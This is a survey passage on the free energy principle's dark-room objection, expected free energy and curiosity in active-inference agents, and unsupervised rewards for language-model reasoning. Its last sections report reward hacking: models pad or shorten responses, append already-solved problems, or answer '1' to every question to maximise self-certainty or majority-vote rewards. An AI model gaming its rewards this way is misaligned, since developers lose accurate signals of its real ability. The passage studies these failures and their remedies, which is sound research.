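A dark room is the least surprising place for a creature adapted to life in caves. Friston accepts this and points out that such animals, called troglophiles, exist. He says a dark-room agent can exist only where creatures can survive in dark rooms. He calls this a deliberate tautology and compares it to natural selection, in which creatures exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. Clark adds that the dark place would also need to be rich in nutrients, unlike the room in the objection.

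Cave animals show that an unchanging environment isn't surprising or unsurprising in itself. But they are a weak test of the principle, which is compatible with an animal that stays in the dark and with one that leaves. We chose the probabilities in the table to produce both behaviours. If the only evidence that an animal expects darkness is that it stays in the dark, the expectation doesn't explain why it stays. Independent evidence could come from the animal's body. Friston's example is the light-sensitive cells in the eye, which respond to a range of wavelengths that reflects an assumption about the light the animal will encounter.

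The reply also works only if the creature's expectations resist change from experience. Suppose the surface creature's probability of 1/64 came from 64 remembered observations, one of which was dark. After 64 steps in the room, 65 of its 128 observations would be dark, and the surprise of darkness would fall from 6 bits to about 1. A creature that learned this way might leave at once, but if it were locked in for a while, it would have no reason to leave when the door opened.

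Thornton's example shows how much an agent's behaviour depends on its model. He imagines four camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. Each sees a pink blob. One crashes into a barrier while trying to see the blob's edges more sharply. Another does nothing, because it expects an image made of blobs. A third wanders into a back room and ends up in front of a tartan flag, whose pattern fits its assumptions about neighbouring pixels. The last recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

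Clark answers that selection would eliminate robots with unsuitable models, so the choice of model is less open than Thornton suggests. Friston makes the stronger claim that for any environment, one model has the lowest average free energy and the best chance of survival. Clark doesn't accept this, because a wood supports many kinds of animals and it is unclear what would make one of them optimal.

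In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), Klein objects to treating existence and good adaptation as the same thing. Natural selection depends on reproduction and on differences in fitness among creatures that already exist. A change in the environment can make an animal sterile without killing it.

### Three problems in one

Sims argues that the dark room stands for three concerns, which is one reason why the two sides often fail to address each other's arguments. The first, which he calls the negative problem, is that minimising surprise seems to mean avoiding all stimulation. Friston's reply addresses this problem, because a lack of stimulation can be surprising under a creature's model. The positive problem is how minimising surprise could produce play, exploration and the use of unexpected opportunities. The problem of triviality is that the principle may fit every possible behaviour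 and so have no empirical content.

Sims illustrates the positive problem with a question from Gershman and Daw, who ask whether someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be so unusual for her. One answer is that she has deeper expectations, such as having enough to eat, which money helps to fulfil. This answer is reasonable, but it solves the problem by adding another expectation to the model, which makes the charge of triviality harder to avoid.

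One can also give up the premise that organisms act only to minimise surprise. Sims discusses mixed theories, in which animals also have reward-seeking habits that they learn by trial and error, without a model of the world. An animal with such habits would leave the room to get food, whether or not hunger surprised it. But one principle would then no longer explain all behaviour. Some theorists, including Clark, try to keep a single principle by having the predictive model determine when a habit takes over. Sims argues that this brings back the original premise, because minimising surprise then governs behaviour again.

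Sims thinks that evolution best explains where the deeper expectations come from. An expectation stored only in the brain should change given enough contrary evidence, whereas metabolism and other bodily traits stay fixed for life. If natural selection is a slow kind of free energy minimisation, as Friston holds, an animal can inherit expectations that a long stay in the dark will not erase. Sims concedes that triviality remains a serious problem for a principle this broad, but he suggests that the principle may still help guide theories about particular mechanisms.

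### Does self-prediction explain anything?

Sun and Firestone mainly object that Friston's reply makes predictive processing trivial. This theory holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the errors. They accept that the reply explains why the creature would leave the room. If people expect not to linger in dark rooms, lingering there causes prediction error, and leaving removes it. But they argue that the reply redefines what counts as surprising, and that the same reasoning could explain anything a person does. By that reasoning, we dance because we predict that we won't stay still, and we give to charity because we predict that we will do good deeds.

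Sun and Firestone compare this to a dispute about behaviourism. B. F. Skinner wanted to explain all human behaviour by reinforcement, and Noam Chomsky listed things that people do without any reward, such as imitating the sound of a car. Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves. According to Chomsky, this was either false or so flexible that it could explain any behaviour. Likewise, in Sun and Firestone's view, either people don't really have predictions about lingering in rooms, or such predictions can be used to explain whatever happens.

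In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that these predictions are optimistic in a principled way. During a famine, the body continues to expect an adequate level of glucose. The resulting error drives the animal to look for food, and the expectation comes true because the animal acted on it. They also argue that everyday explanations are circular too, since "because we want to act charitably" adds little to an explanation of why people give to charity. This is a fair criticism of explanations that cite only a desire, but it doesn't show that a prediction explains more than the desire it replaces.

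Sun and Firestone respond in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) by imagining a "Homeostatic Room" with a drip that supplies the right nutrients, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. A creature whose optimism concerned only its body should be content to stay there, but a person probably would not. To explain why a person would leave, the theory needs optimistic predictions about seeing friends or going on hikes. For an ascetic, it would need a prediction of solitary meditation instead. What counts as optimistic depends on what each person wants, so Sun and Firestone conclude that the theory has reintroduced desires under another name.

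### Whether predictions can replace desires

We usually explain an action by a belief and a desire. For example, someone drinks because she wants to quench her thirst and believes that water will do it. Predictive processing explains the action using only her prediction that she is drinking. If she isn't drinking, she can remove the prediction error by getting a glass of water or by dropping the prediction. Dropping the prediction seems easier, so the theory has to explain why she gets the water instead.

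The prediction could be one that she can't revise, such as "I drink when I'm thirsty". But Sun and Firestone report Klein's counterexamples of people who don't drink when they're thirsty because they are fasting, on hunger strike or surrounded by unsafe water, so the prediction must be open to revision. We could add an exception for each case, but it would be unclear how exceptions for religious fasts got into a prediction that experience can't change.

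Van de Cruys and colleagues base their answer on precision, the confidence that the brain attaches to a prediction or an error. Precise predictions resist contrary evidence and lead to action, while the brain revises imprecise ones. Predictions about bodily needs have high precision from birth, but in a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision. A child who thinks she is brilliant at maths and then does badly lowers her expectations, which had worked like a goal and now work more like a belief. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that the brain learns when to act on an error and when to update its predictions.

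Precision can therefore account for both the person who drinks and the one who refuses. But unless we can measure it separately, we have to infer it from what people do, as we would infer the strength of a desire. Van de Cruys and colleagues point to placebo research, where changing how confident people are that a treatment will relieve their pain also changes how much relief they get. This is the right kind of evidence because the confidence is known before the outcome, but it would be much harder to get for a hunger strike.

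Pessimistic predictions are also a problem for the theory. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may bring less cash or ask friends to keep an eye on her. Sun and Firestone argue that if predictions fulfil themselves through action, this one should make her drink more, and her friends should encourage her because they now expect it too. A defender can answer that only precise predictions about bodily movement directly produce action, so a general prediction about the evening need not. But then some predictions motivate action and others don't, which is close to the old distinction between desires and beliefs.

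Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that the literature has mixed up two theories on this point. Optimistic predictive processing reduces desires to a kind of belief. Preference predictive processing adds states that work like desires, which makes it resemble reinforcement learning. A preference theory can easily explain why people leave a dark room, but it doesn't explain motivation by prediction alone. Clark defends the optimistic theory in *Beyond desire?* (2020), treating desires as webs of prior beliefs that shape what the brain predicts.

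Klein also doubts that a brain could work this way quickly enough. In an unpublished note, *Predictive Processing* (2020), he imagines opening the front door and finding an elephant. In standard versions of the theory, the brain passes on only the error in its prediction. If the error signal shows only that the prediction was wrong, the brain needs many more guesses. If it describes the whole difference between the prediction and the elephant, it contains as much information as a description of the elephant. Klein accepts that prediction saves effort in some tasks, such as controlling movement, but he argues that a theory can match behaviour perfectly without identifying the mechanism that produces it.

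### Accurate models and useful ones

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, attribute the paradox mainly to the long-standing belief that an agent should carry an accurate model of the world, and they use a simulated agent to examine this belief. They call it a legacy of cognitivism, the traditional view of thinking as computation over such models. If the model is meant to describe the room, it should soon predict darkness, and the prediction errors disappear. But a model meant to guide action can keep predicting food in an empty room, and the errors remain until the agent finds some.

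Like Friston, they undermine the premise that a dark room minimises surprise, but they do so by questioning what a model is for. Their diagnosis fits well with optimistic predictions, which are inaccurate until the creature acts on them. It also explains why the surface creature with 64 memories, which revised its model to match the room, would get stuck. But if a model no longer has to match the world, something else has to determine which inaccuracies it contains, and here too that has to come from evolution, the body or a designer.

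### What would count against the principle

Defenders have answered this question in different ways. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, call the principle almost tautological and say that, as a mathematical statement, it cannot be falsified. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't tell anyone how to throw a ball but can be used to calculate the path of a particular throw. In their view, a specific model of a specific creature is a falsifiable theory. Van de Cruys and colleagues make the bolder claim that once we know an organism's body, environment and initial expectations, everything else it does must follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

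That claim suggests a fair test. Researchers would first have to fix the expectations, using evidence such as the glucose levels an animal can tolerate or the conditions it grew up in, and then predict what it does somewhere new. A theory that derives human expectations from bodily needs alone implies that people would stay in the Homeostatic Room, so it would be wrong if they left. A defender could add an expectation of company, but would need evidence for it besides the fact that people left.

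No single result of this kind would refute the principle itself, because researchers could always replace the failed model with another. Repeated failures would still count against the claim that minimising surprise explains all behaviour, particularly if theories that treat beliefs and desires as separate made better predictions with fewer adjustments. Sun and Firestone suggest asking which mental phenomena the framework helps to explain. Klein concluded in 2018 that the principle may survive the dark-room objection, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false. Sims compares such a model to a frictionless plane in physics.

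At the end of the 2012 conversation, Friston listed abilities such as attention, planning, exploration and understanding other minds, and said he would look for a better model if free energy minimisation alone had not produced plausible accounts of them all in a few years. The theory has since changed in a way that affects the objection. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) describes the current version, in which perception minimises free energy, which bounds past and present surprise, but actions minimise expected free energy, which concerns the future. An action can therefore increase surprise now if it is likely to reduce it later. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) uses this to explain why a creature would leave the dark room.

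## Expected free energy and the role of built-in preferences

Seth and colleagues argue that an agent leaves the dark room because what it learns outside helps it avoid prediction errors later. Active inference quantifies this idea by giving each plan a score, the expected free energy, and the agent favours plans with low scores.

### Risk and ambiguity

The score compares two sets of probabilities. The agent's model predicts how likely each observation is under the plan, while its prior preferences give high probability to the observations that evolution or a designer has led it to expect. Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling active inference*, give the example of a blood temperature of 37°C. For one step of a plan,

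expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

risk = Σ predicted(o) · log₂ [predicted(o) / preferred(o)]

ambiguity = average of H(o given s) over the possible hidden states s

Risk is the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones. It is zero if the agent expects exactly the mix of observations it prefers. Ambiguity is the entropy that would remain in the observations if the agent knew the hidden state of the world, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty.

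Rearranging the sum shows where curiosity comes in. The risk equals the average surprise under the preferences minus H(o), the entropy of the predicted observations. Adding the ambiguity gives

expected free energy = average of −log₂ preferred(o) − [H(o) − average of H(o given s)]

The part in brackets is the expected information gain, which was 0.31 bits for the first toss of the coin from the drawer. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) proves that the two forms are equal. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) adds that stating risk in terms of observations assumes that the agent's approximate beliefs are close to a perfect reasoner's.

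### Scoring the three rooms

If the agent has flat preferences, each of the 16 symbols has a preferred probability of 1/16. Every observation then has 4 bits of surprise under those preferences, so only the information gain distinguishes the options.

| Option | Risk (bits) | Ambiguity (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Expected free energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
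| TV | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Untried lever | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Known lever | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The TV has no risk because it shows all 16 symbols equally often, as the preferences specify, but its ambiguity cancels this advantage. An untried lever shows one of eight symbols with equal probability. Each is twice as likely as the agent prefers, so the risk is 1 bit. The lever has no ambiguity because its setting determines the symbol.

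The agent therefore explores. Over 16 steps, pulling each lever once and then doing anything scores 8 × 1 + 8 × 4 = 40 bits, compared with 64 for staying in the dark room or watching the TV. Once the agent knows all the levers, every option scores 4, so it has no reason to choose one over another. If it didn't know the TV's odds, it would watch the TV next, because Tschantz and colleagues also count information about the model's parameters. The TV would soon offer very little of that information, though.

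Now suppose the agent prefers darkness, with a preferred probability of 0.85 for the symbol D and 0.01 for each of the others. The dark room scores 0.23 bits, an untried lever 3.64, the TV 6.24 and a known lever 6.64, so the agent goes to the dark room and stays there. Planning further ahead doesn't change this, because each first pull of a lever scores 3.41 bits more than a step in the dark, and nothing the agent learns from it could make a later step score below 0.23.

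Curiosity can outweigh a mild preference for darkness. The 3 bits of information from a lever offset a factor of 2³ = 8 in preferred probability, so the agent explores first if its preferences make D less than eight times as probable as each other symbol. This corresponds to a preferred probability for D below about 0.35.

If the agent instead prefers food, the same formula makes it search. Suppose food is F, one of the eight symbols that each lever might show, and has a preferred probability of 0.85. An untried lever now scores 2.84 bits, the TV 6.24 and the dark room 6.64, so the agent tries levers until one shows F. It then keeps pulling that lever, which scores 0.23 bits per step, and ignores the rest. There is a 34% chance that no lever shows F, in which case the agent ends up at the TV, the only place where F still appears occasionally.

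The information term therefore makes the agent explore while it has something to learn, and the preferences determine where it settles. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) calls the preference prior "the key component that defines the behaviour of the agent". Whether such preferences are a reward under another name is a separate question.

### Whether planning ahead implies curiosity

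Seth and colleagues say that the information term arises "naturally" from the mathematics rather than being added for convenience. They argue that knowledge helps an agent reduce future surprise. But the term rewards knowledge even when it doesn't do this. With flat preferences, every observation has 4 bits of surprise under those preferences, so learning about the levers can't reduce the agent's future surprise, but the agent still pulls every lever.

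This makes the term useful for answering Sun and Firestone's objection that people don't explore only for long-term benefit, but it also means that the argument about long-term benefit can't fully justify the term. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain the details of why people ride roller coasters or read poetry. They see the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses, such as ones about eye movements that gather information.

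Three of the four wrote the paper they cite for the mathematics. There, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, examine the usual argument for expected free energy. It says that agents minimise free energy, so they must expect to go on doing so, and because the future is uncertain, they must minimise its expected value. Millidge and colleagues reply that this doesn't determine which formula to use. They define a more direct extension, the free energy of the future:

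free energy of the future = average of [ln q(s after o) − ln p(s, o)]

expected free energy = average of [ln q(s before o) − ln p(s, o)]

Here q(s before o) is what the agent believes about the hidden state before the future observation, q(s after o) is what it will believe afterwards, and p is a model that includes its preferences. Ordinary free energy uses the updated beliefs, as the first formula does. Subtracting one formula from the other leaves the average of ln [q(s after o) / q(s before o)], which is the expected information gain. Therefore

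expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gain

Curiosity appears in this derivation because the second formula subtracts it. Millidge and colleagues also show that the free energy of the future is never below the expected surprise under the preferences, so lowering it lowers the maximum that surprise can reach. Expected free energy is usually below the expected surprise, and an agent can reduce it by widening the gap between them. For example, under flat preferences, an untried lever has an expected surprise of 4 bits but an expected free energy of 1 bit. This example contradicts Tschantz and colleagues, who described expected free energy as an upper bound on expected surprise in 2019.

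Whether the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration, as Millidge and colleagues say it does, depends on how preferences enter the model. If the agent has preferences over observations and exact beliefs, the free energy of the future is the expected surprise under those preferences. With flat preferences, this is 4 bits everywhere, so the agent is indifferent to information. If the model has no preferences and only predicts what each room shows, the dark room scores 0 bits, an untried lever 3 and the TV 4, so the agent would choose the dark room.

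#### A proposed replacement

Millidge and colleagues propose another objective, the free energy of the expected future. It measures how far the agent's predicted observations and hidden states diverge from those it prefers. It also rewards information gain, and it reduces to ordinary free energy once the observation is known. They suggest it could replace expected free energy in many agents with few other changes.

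However, the new objective equals expected free energy minus the ambiguity, so it also rewards the agent for visiting states with unpredictable observations. Millidge and colleagues present this as another exploratory term. In the three-room example, it can draw the agent to the noisy TV when the preferences are flat.

| What the agent minimises | Dark room | TV | Untried lever |
|---|---|---|---|
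| Expected free energy | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Free energy of the future | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Free energy of the future, with no preferences in the model | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The agent with the last objective watches the TV from the start, because the TV shows exactly the mix of symbols the agent prefers and the objective does not penalize noise. With the strong preference for darkness, the agent would choose the dark room (0.23 bits) over the TV (2.24 bits).

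#### The derivation from physics

Defenders of expected free energy also argue for it from the physics of systems that persist. In *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (2020), Da Costa, Parr and colleagues start with a system that returns to a typical range of states after a disturbance, and they treat the long-run probabilities of those states as its preferences. They hold that if a boundary such as skin also separates the system from its surroundings, its most likely courses of action are those that minimise expected free energy. Friston and colleagues give a related account in terms of paths of least action. According to *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), which takes the same approach, a system whose preferences we ignore maximises expected information gain.

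Millidge and colleagues answer in a footnote that this derivation relies on another quantity, a Gibbs free energy, whose use as an objective needs its own justification. They limit their criticism to models with discrete time steps and allow that a principled origin for curiosity may exist in continuous time. They also reject two simpler derivations. One assumes that observations are independent of the hidden states, so observations could reveal nothing about the world. The other assumes that beliefs are the same before and after an observation, so the agent never learns.

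The derivation from physics also has limited use for a designer, because it describes systems that already keep themselves in a steady state. A new agent has no long-run behaviour from which to infer its preferences. A system that had always lived in the dark would prefer darkness, so the derivation doesn't by itself exclude the dark room.

There is also disagreement about how the two kinds of free energy are related. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) treats ordinary free energy as a special case of expected free energy that applies to the present, when the observations are known. Millidge and colleagues deny this. When the coin from the drawer lands heads, ordinary free energy with correct beliefs is 0.42 bits. The formula for expected free energy gives 0.33 bits if we use the agent's beliefs from before the toss, and 0.42 only if we use the updated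 beliefs. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) interprets expected free energy as the free energy the agent is likely to have later, but grants that this common description is "not entirely correct".

None of this is a reason to avoid using the information term in practice. Millidge and colleagues accept the usual argument that exploration can hurt performance in the short term but improve it later, and note that designers of other curious agents give the same reason. They think a principled derivation would have to model several connected time steps and how the agent learns, so that information is valuable because of what the agent can later do with it.

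### When the agent misjudges the noise

The ambiguity term keeps an agent away from the TV only if its model correctly identifies the noise. *Active inference and deep generative modeling for cognitive ultrasound* (2024) describes a simplification for agents that choose what to measure. If measurement noise is the same whatever the agent does, subtracting its entropy doesn't change which action is best. The agent can then maximise information gain by choosing the action whose predicted observations have the highest entropy. The assumption of constant noise is often reasonable for a sensor, whose noise may not depend on where it points.

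In the three rooms, the amount of noise depends entirely on the agent's choice. An agent that uses this simplification would prefer the TV, with an entropy of 4 bits, to an untried lever with 3 bits. It would have the original noisy-TV problem even though its designer meant it to maximise information gain.

The problem can also return even if the agent's predictions are correct. We have treated the TV's symbol as a random observation, but a designer could treat it as a part of the hidden state that changes at random before each look. Looking then reveals the hidden state completely, so the ambiguity drops from 4 bits to 0. With flat preferences, the TV's score also drops to 0, which beats the lever's 1. Both models predict the same symbols with the same probabilities, but an agent using the second model stays at the TV forever because it can discover a new hidden state at every step.

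Agents based on neural networks learn their hidden states, so their resistance to noise depends partly on what those states come to represent. In *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) tested a reward that measures how far an observation shifts the agent's beliefs about its hidden state. They compared six types of agents in T-shaped mazes, including one that grew from a single T to a double and then a triple one. Each type had no curiosity, curiosity about prediction errors or curiosity about hidden states, with or without a bonus for varied actions. Noise hindered the agents rewarded for prediction error, while those with hidden-state curiosity resisted it. This is evidence that learned hidden states can leave out enough of the noise to protect the agent, although the formula doesn't guarantee this.

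Even if it estimated the noise perfectly, an agent with flat preferences would have no goal once it had little left to learn, as with Furutanpey and Dustdar's PRIME in the maze.

### Preferences learned from experience

Someone has to choose the agent's preferences. *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference* (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as one of the main difficulties in applying active inference to complex environments, particularly if the designer must specify what the agent should prefer at each step towards a goal. The paper's method computes preferences from the final goal state alone, but the designer still chooses that state.

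An agent could instead learn its preferences from what it observes. *Active inference* (2019) tested this in a game where the aim is to fetch a Frisbee without falling into a hole. The agents started with flat preferences, favoring neither the Frisbee nor the hole, and could become "hole-seeking or Frisbee-seeking agents".

In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when such an agent keeps updating its preferences. Their method, Pepper, trains a world model and then freezes it. The agent starts with a count of 1 for every possible state and acts to minimise expected free energy. After each episode, it adds the states it visited to the counts, so it comes to prefer states it has visited more often.

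A simplified version in the three-room world shows how this can create a dark-room agent. Suppose the agent counts the symbols it sees, starting from 1 for each of the 16. After n steps in the dark, D is n + 1 times as probable under its preferences as any other symbol. An untried lever can outweigh a factor of 8, but after eight steps the factor is 9, and the agent prefers to stay in the dark.

Sajid and colleagues first used a reward-free version of FrozenLake, a game in which the agent moves across a grid of ice, holes and goals. They ran ten copies for 50 episodes and changed the map at different rates. To measure exploration, they compared the agent's routes in different episodes.

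- On a fixed map, agents that learned preferences over states kept to a small part of the lake.
- They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps, and often took long routes from where they started.
- When the map changed at every step, they went back to satisfying their preferences and moved directly to one of two locations, whatever the map looked like.

Sajid and colleagues compare the constantly changing map to a noisy TV and conclude that the agents can disregard noise. The agents did disregard it, but by returning to familiar places, which would be a poor result if the designer had wanted them to explore.

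The second environment was closer to a literal dark room. It was a small 3D room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles that changed from time to time. Despite the information term, the agents developed a strong preference for looking at grey walls, and those that started right next to a wall stayed there. Sajid and colleagues attribute this to the small number of possible states, the speed at which the preference for grey built up, and a world model that predicted the future well.

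When the researchers removed the agents' accumulated preferences in another experiment, the agents explored consistently. Continual forgetting could therefore prevent this kind of settling, but it would also erase useful preferences. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who gives up the reward function loses the main way to tell the agent what to do. They advise against using Pepper where the agent's behaviour must be controlled, as in autonomous vehicles, unless the agent learns precise preferences under supervision.

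## Language models trained on their own certainty or uncertainty

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks the next one at random according to those probabilities. The agents in the previous sections mostly predicted observations from a game or a room, but a language model answering a maths question produces the next token itself, so the same probabilities are both its prediction and its policy. It can therefore lower its surprise by making its own choices more predictable, without learning anything.

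Researchers measure a language model's uncertainty either at each token, as the entropy of the model's probabilities, or at the final answer, by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. Both measures are attractive as rewards because they don't require known answers. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards a model for matching a known solution, which limits training to questions that somebody has already solved. Models also tend to be more certain when they are right, so training a model to be more certain might make it right more often.

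### Rewarding confident tokens

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, trained models to minimise entropy without any labelled data. One of their methods, EM-RL, uses a single reward,

reward = −(H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ)

where Hₜ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for token t and n is the length of the response. On Qwen-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, they report that EM-RL matched or beat standard methods that trained on 60,000 labelled examples. Another method, EM-INF, does no training and only sharpens the probabilities while the model writes. With it, Qwen-32B matched or beat commercial models of 2024, such as GPT-4o, on a scientific coding benchmark. Since EM-INF leaves the model's parameters unchanged, the model must already have had the ability it needed.

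Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, proposed a different measure, self-certainty. It is the divergence of the model's probabilities from a uniform distribution, averaged over the tokens of the response. For one token,

self-certainty = −(1/V) · Σ log₂ (V · p)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and the sum runs over every token in it. A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to compare this with entropy.

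| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy (bits) | Self-certainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 49%, 49%, 1%, 1% | 1.14 | 1.84 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.24 | 2.99 |
| 99.7%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.03 | 5.48 |

Entropy can't fall below 0, so a model that already strongly favours one token can reduce it only slightly further. Self-certainty has no upper limit and keeps rising as the model makes the other tokens less probable. Neither measure depends on whether the favoured token is correct.

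Zhao and colleagues used their method, Intuitor, to train models on 7,500 maths problems. The model writes several responses to each problem, and training reinforces those with above-average self-certainty. The smaller models received 58 updates of 128 problems each, about one pass through the set. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on two maths benchmarks and two coding benchmarks.

| Reward | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval-O (code) |
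|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Known answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| The model's most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty came close to known answers in maths and did better in code, although the training problems contained no code.

Part of these gains comes from learning to respond properly rather than to reason. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. After training with Intuitor, it scored 71.1%, but it can't have learned all of that mathematics from its own certainty. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) gives the same explanation for its largest gains, which came from models that had struggled to follow instructions. It also reports strong gains for models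 that already followed instructions well, whereas *No Free Lunch* (2025) found little improvement in instruction-tuned models.

Some of the improvement might come from training on any reward, even a random one. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy* (2025) cites several studies in which random rewards raised benchmark scores. But when Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on random rewards, it became much worse, so the certainty signal mattered at least in their set-up.

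#### How the token rewards fail

Zhao and colleagues also trained models with the entropy reward. After only a few updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already tended to repeat itself, wrote the same character over and over, whatever the question. The larger Qwen2.5-3B at first improved about as much with the entropy reward as with Intuitor. Over two passes through the data, however, the model trained with the entropy reward steadily lost accuracy and its responses grew longer, while the accuracy of the model trained with Intuitor stayed near its peak.

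A model can easily exploit such rewards by changing the length of its responses. If the reward is the log probability of the whole response, each extra token can only lower it, so the model learns to write shorter responses. If the reward is the average per token, predictable padding raises it. For example, ten tokens with 1 bit of surprise each average 1 bit per token, and adding ten tokens with no surprise halves that average. When Zhao and colleagues tried both rewards, responses collapsed in length under the whole-response reward and grew too long under the per-token average, and both rewards destabilised training.

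A model could exploit self-certainty in a similar way when a fixed copy of the original model did the scoring. After about 100 updates, the model being trained began adding an already-solved problem to the end of its answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by letting the current model score its own responses. But with their original settings, the 7-billion-parameter model also drifted into solving unrelated problems. They had to simplify its instructions, lower the learning rate and sample more responses per question before training became stable.

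### Rewarding agreement

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, ignore the individual tokens and look only at final answers. The model answers the same question 64 times, and the most common answer serves as the label:

reward = 1 if a response ends in the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model trains on the test questions without seeing the solutions. Training lasted 80 episodes on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and 10 on the much larger MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

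After training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average single response on the AMC competition problems beat the model's own initial majority vote by more than 20 percentage points. This can happen because the labels improve along with the model, and what the model learns on one question can help with others. The gains on MATH-500 shrank as the problems got harder, from 45 points at the easiest level to 17 at the hardest, which fits the idea that the method depends on what the model already knows.

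#### When the vote is wrong

At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the voted labels were correct, but Zuo and colleagues calculate that 92% of the rewards were correct. A wrong label can still produce the correct reward, because a wrong response gets the 0 it should get as long as it differs from the label. They call this a "lucky hit".

The 92% figure makes the reward look better than it is. Suppose that out of 64 responses, ten give the wrong answer 12, six give the right answer 15, and the other 48 are scattered over different wrong answers. The vote picks 12. Those 48 responses correctly get a reward of 0, so 75% of the rewards are right. But every response that gets a reward of 1 is wrong, and training makes the answer 12 more likely.

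The effect then reinforces itself. Suppose the most common answer starts with 40% of the responses and a rival with 35%, and each round of training doubles the weight of the most common answer relative to all the others.

| Round | Most common answer | Rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 96% if the most common answer is right, but falls from 35% to 3% if the rival is right. The average reward rises to 0.96 in both cases, so the designer can't use it to tell which is happening. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that, under this reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 whether or not the answer is correct. The danger is greatest on hard problems. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026)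 points out that on such problems the majority answer may reflect a systematic error.

### One answer for every question

The agreement reward only compares responses to the same question, so a model that gives the same answer to every question gets a perfect score. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to do this when they trained it on this reward, with 16 questions per step and 32 responses to each.

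When the model trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult maths problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose as fast as it did when the reward used known answers. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, before the model had seen all the problems once, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered 1 to every question and added a few unrelated words, such as "espionage" or "drained", which Shafayat and colleagues describe as essentially random. The final answer had become completely predictable, but the rest of the text, which did not affect the reward, had turned into noise.

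Sometimes training leaves the model's reasoning coherent and correct but makes it give final answers that don't follow from that reasoning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training with the same reward on science questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel, then answered 0.

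#### Why a small test set is safer

Shafayat and colleagues saw no such collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model soon settled on one answer for nearly every problem. Once all 32 responses to a question agree, they get the same reward, so none scores above average and there is nothing left to reinforce. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model collapses on a large set because it keeps meeting new questions on which its responses disagree. Training on each of these questions pushes the model towards more agreement, and the simplest way to agree on questions it hasn't seen yet is to give them all the same answer.

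Several of their remedies follow from this. They could stop training at the peak by testing the model on a small labelled sample, as little as 1% of DAPO. They could also train on the easiest third of the problems, where the reward soon reached about 0.9. That left little to gain from cheating, and accuracy held up over three passes. This worked even when they picked the easy problems without labels, by how strongly the model's responses agreed.

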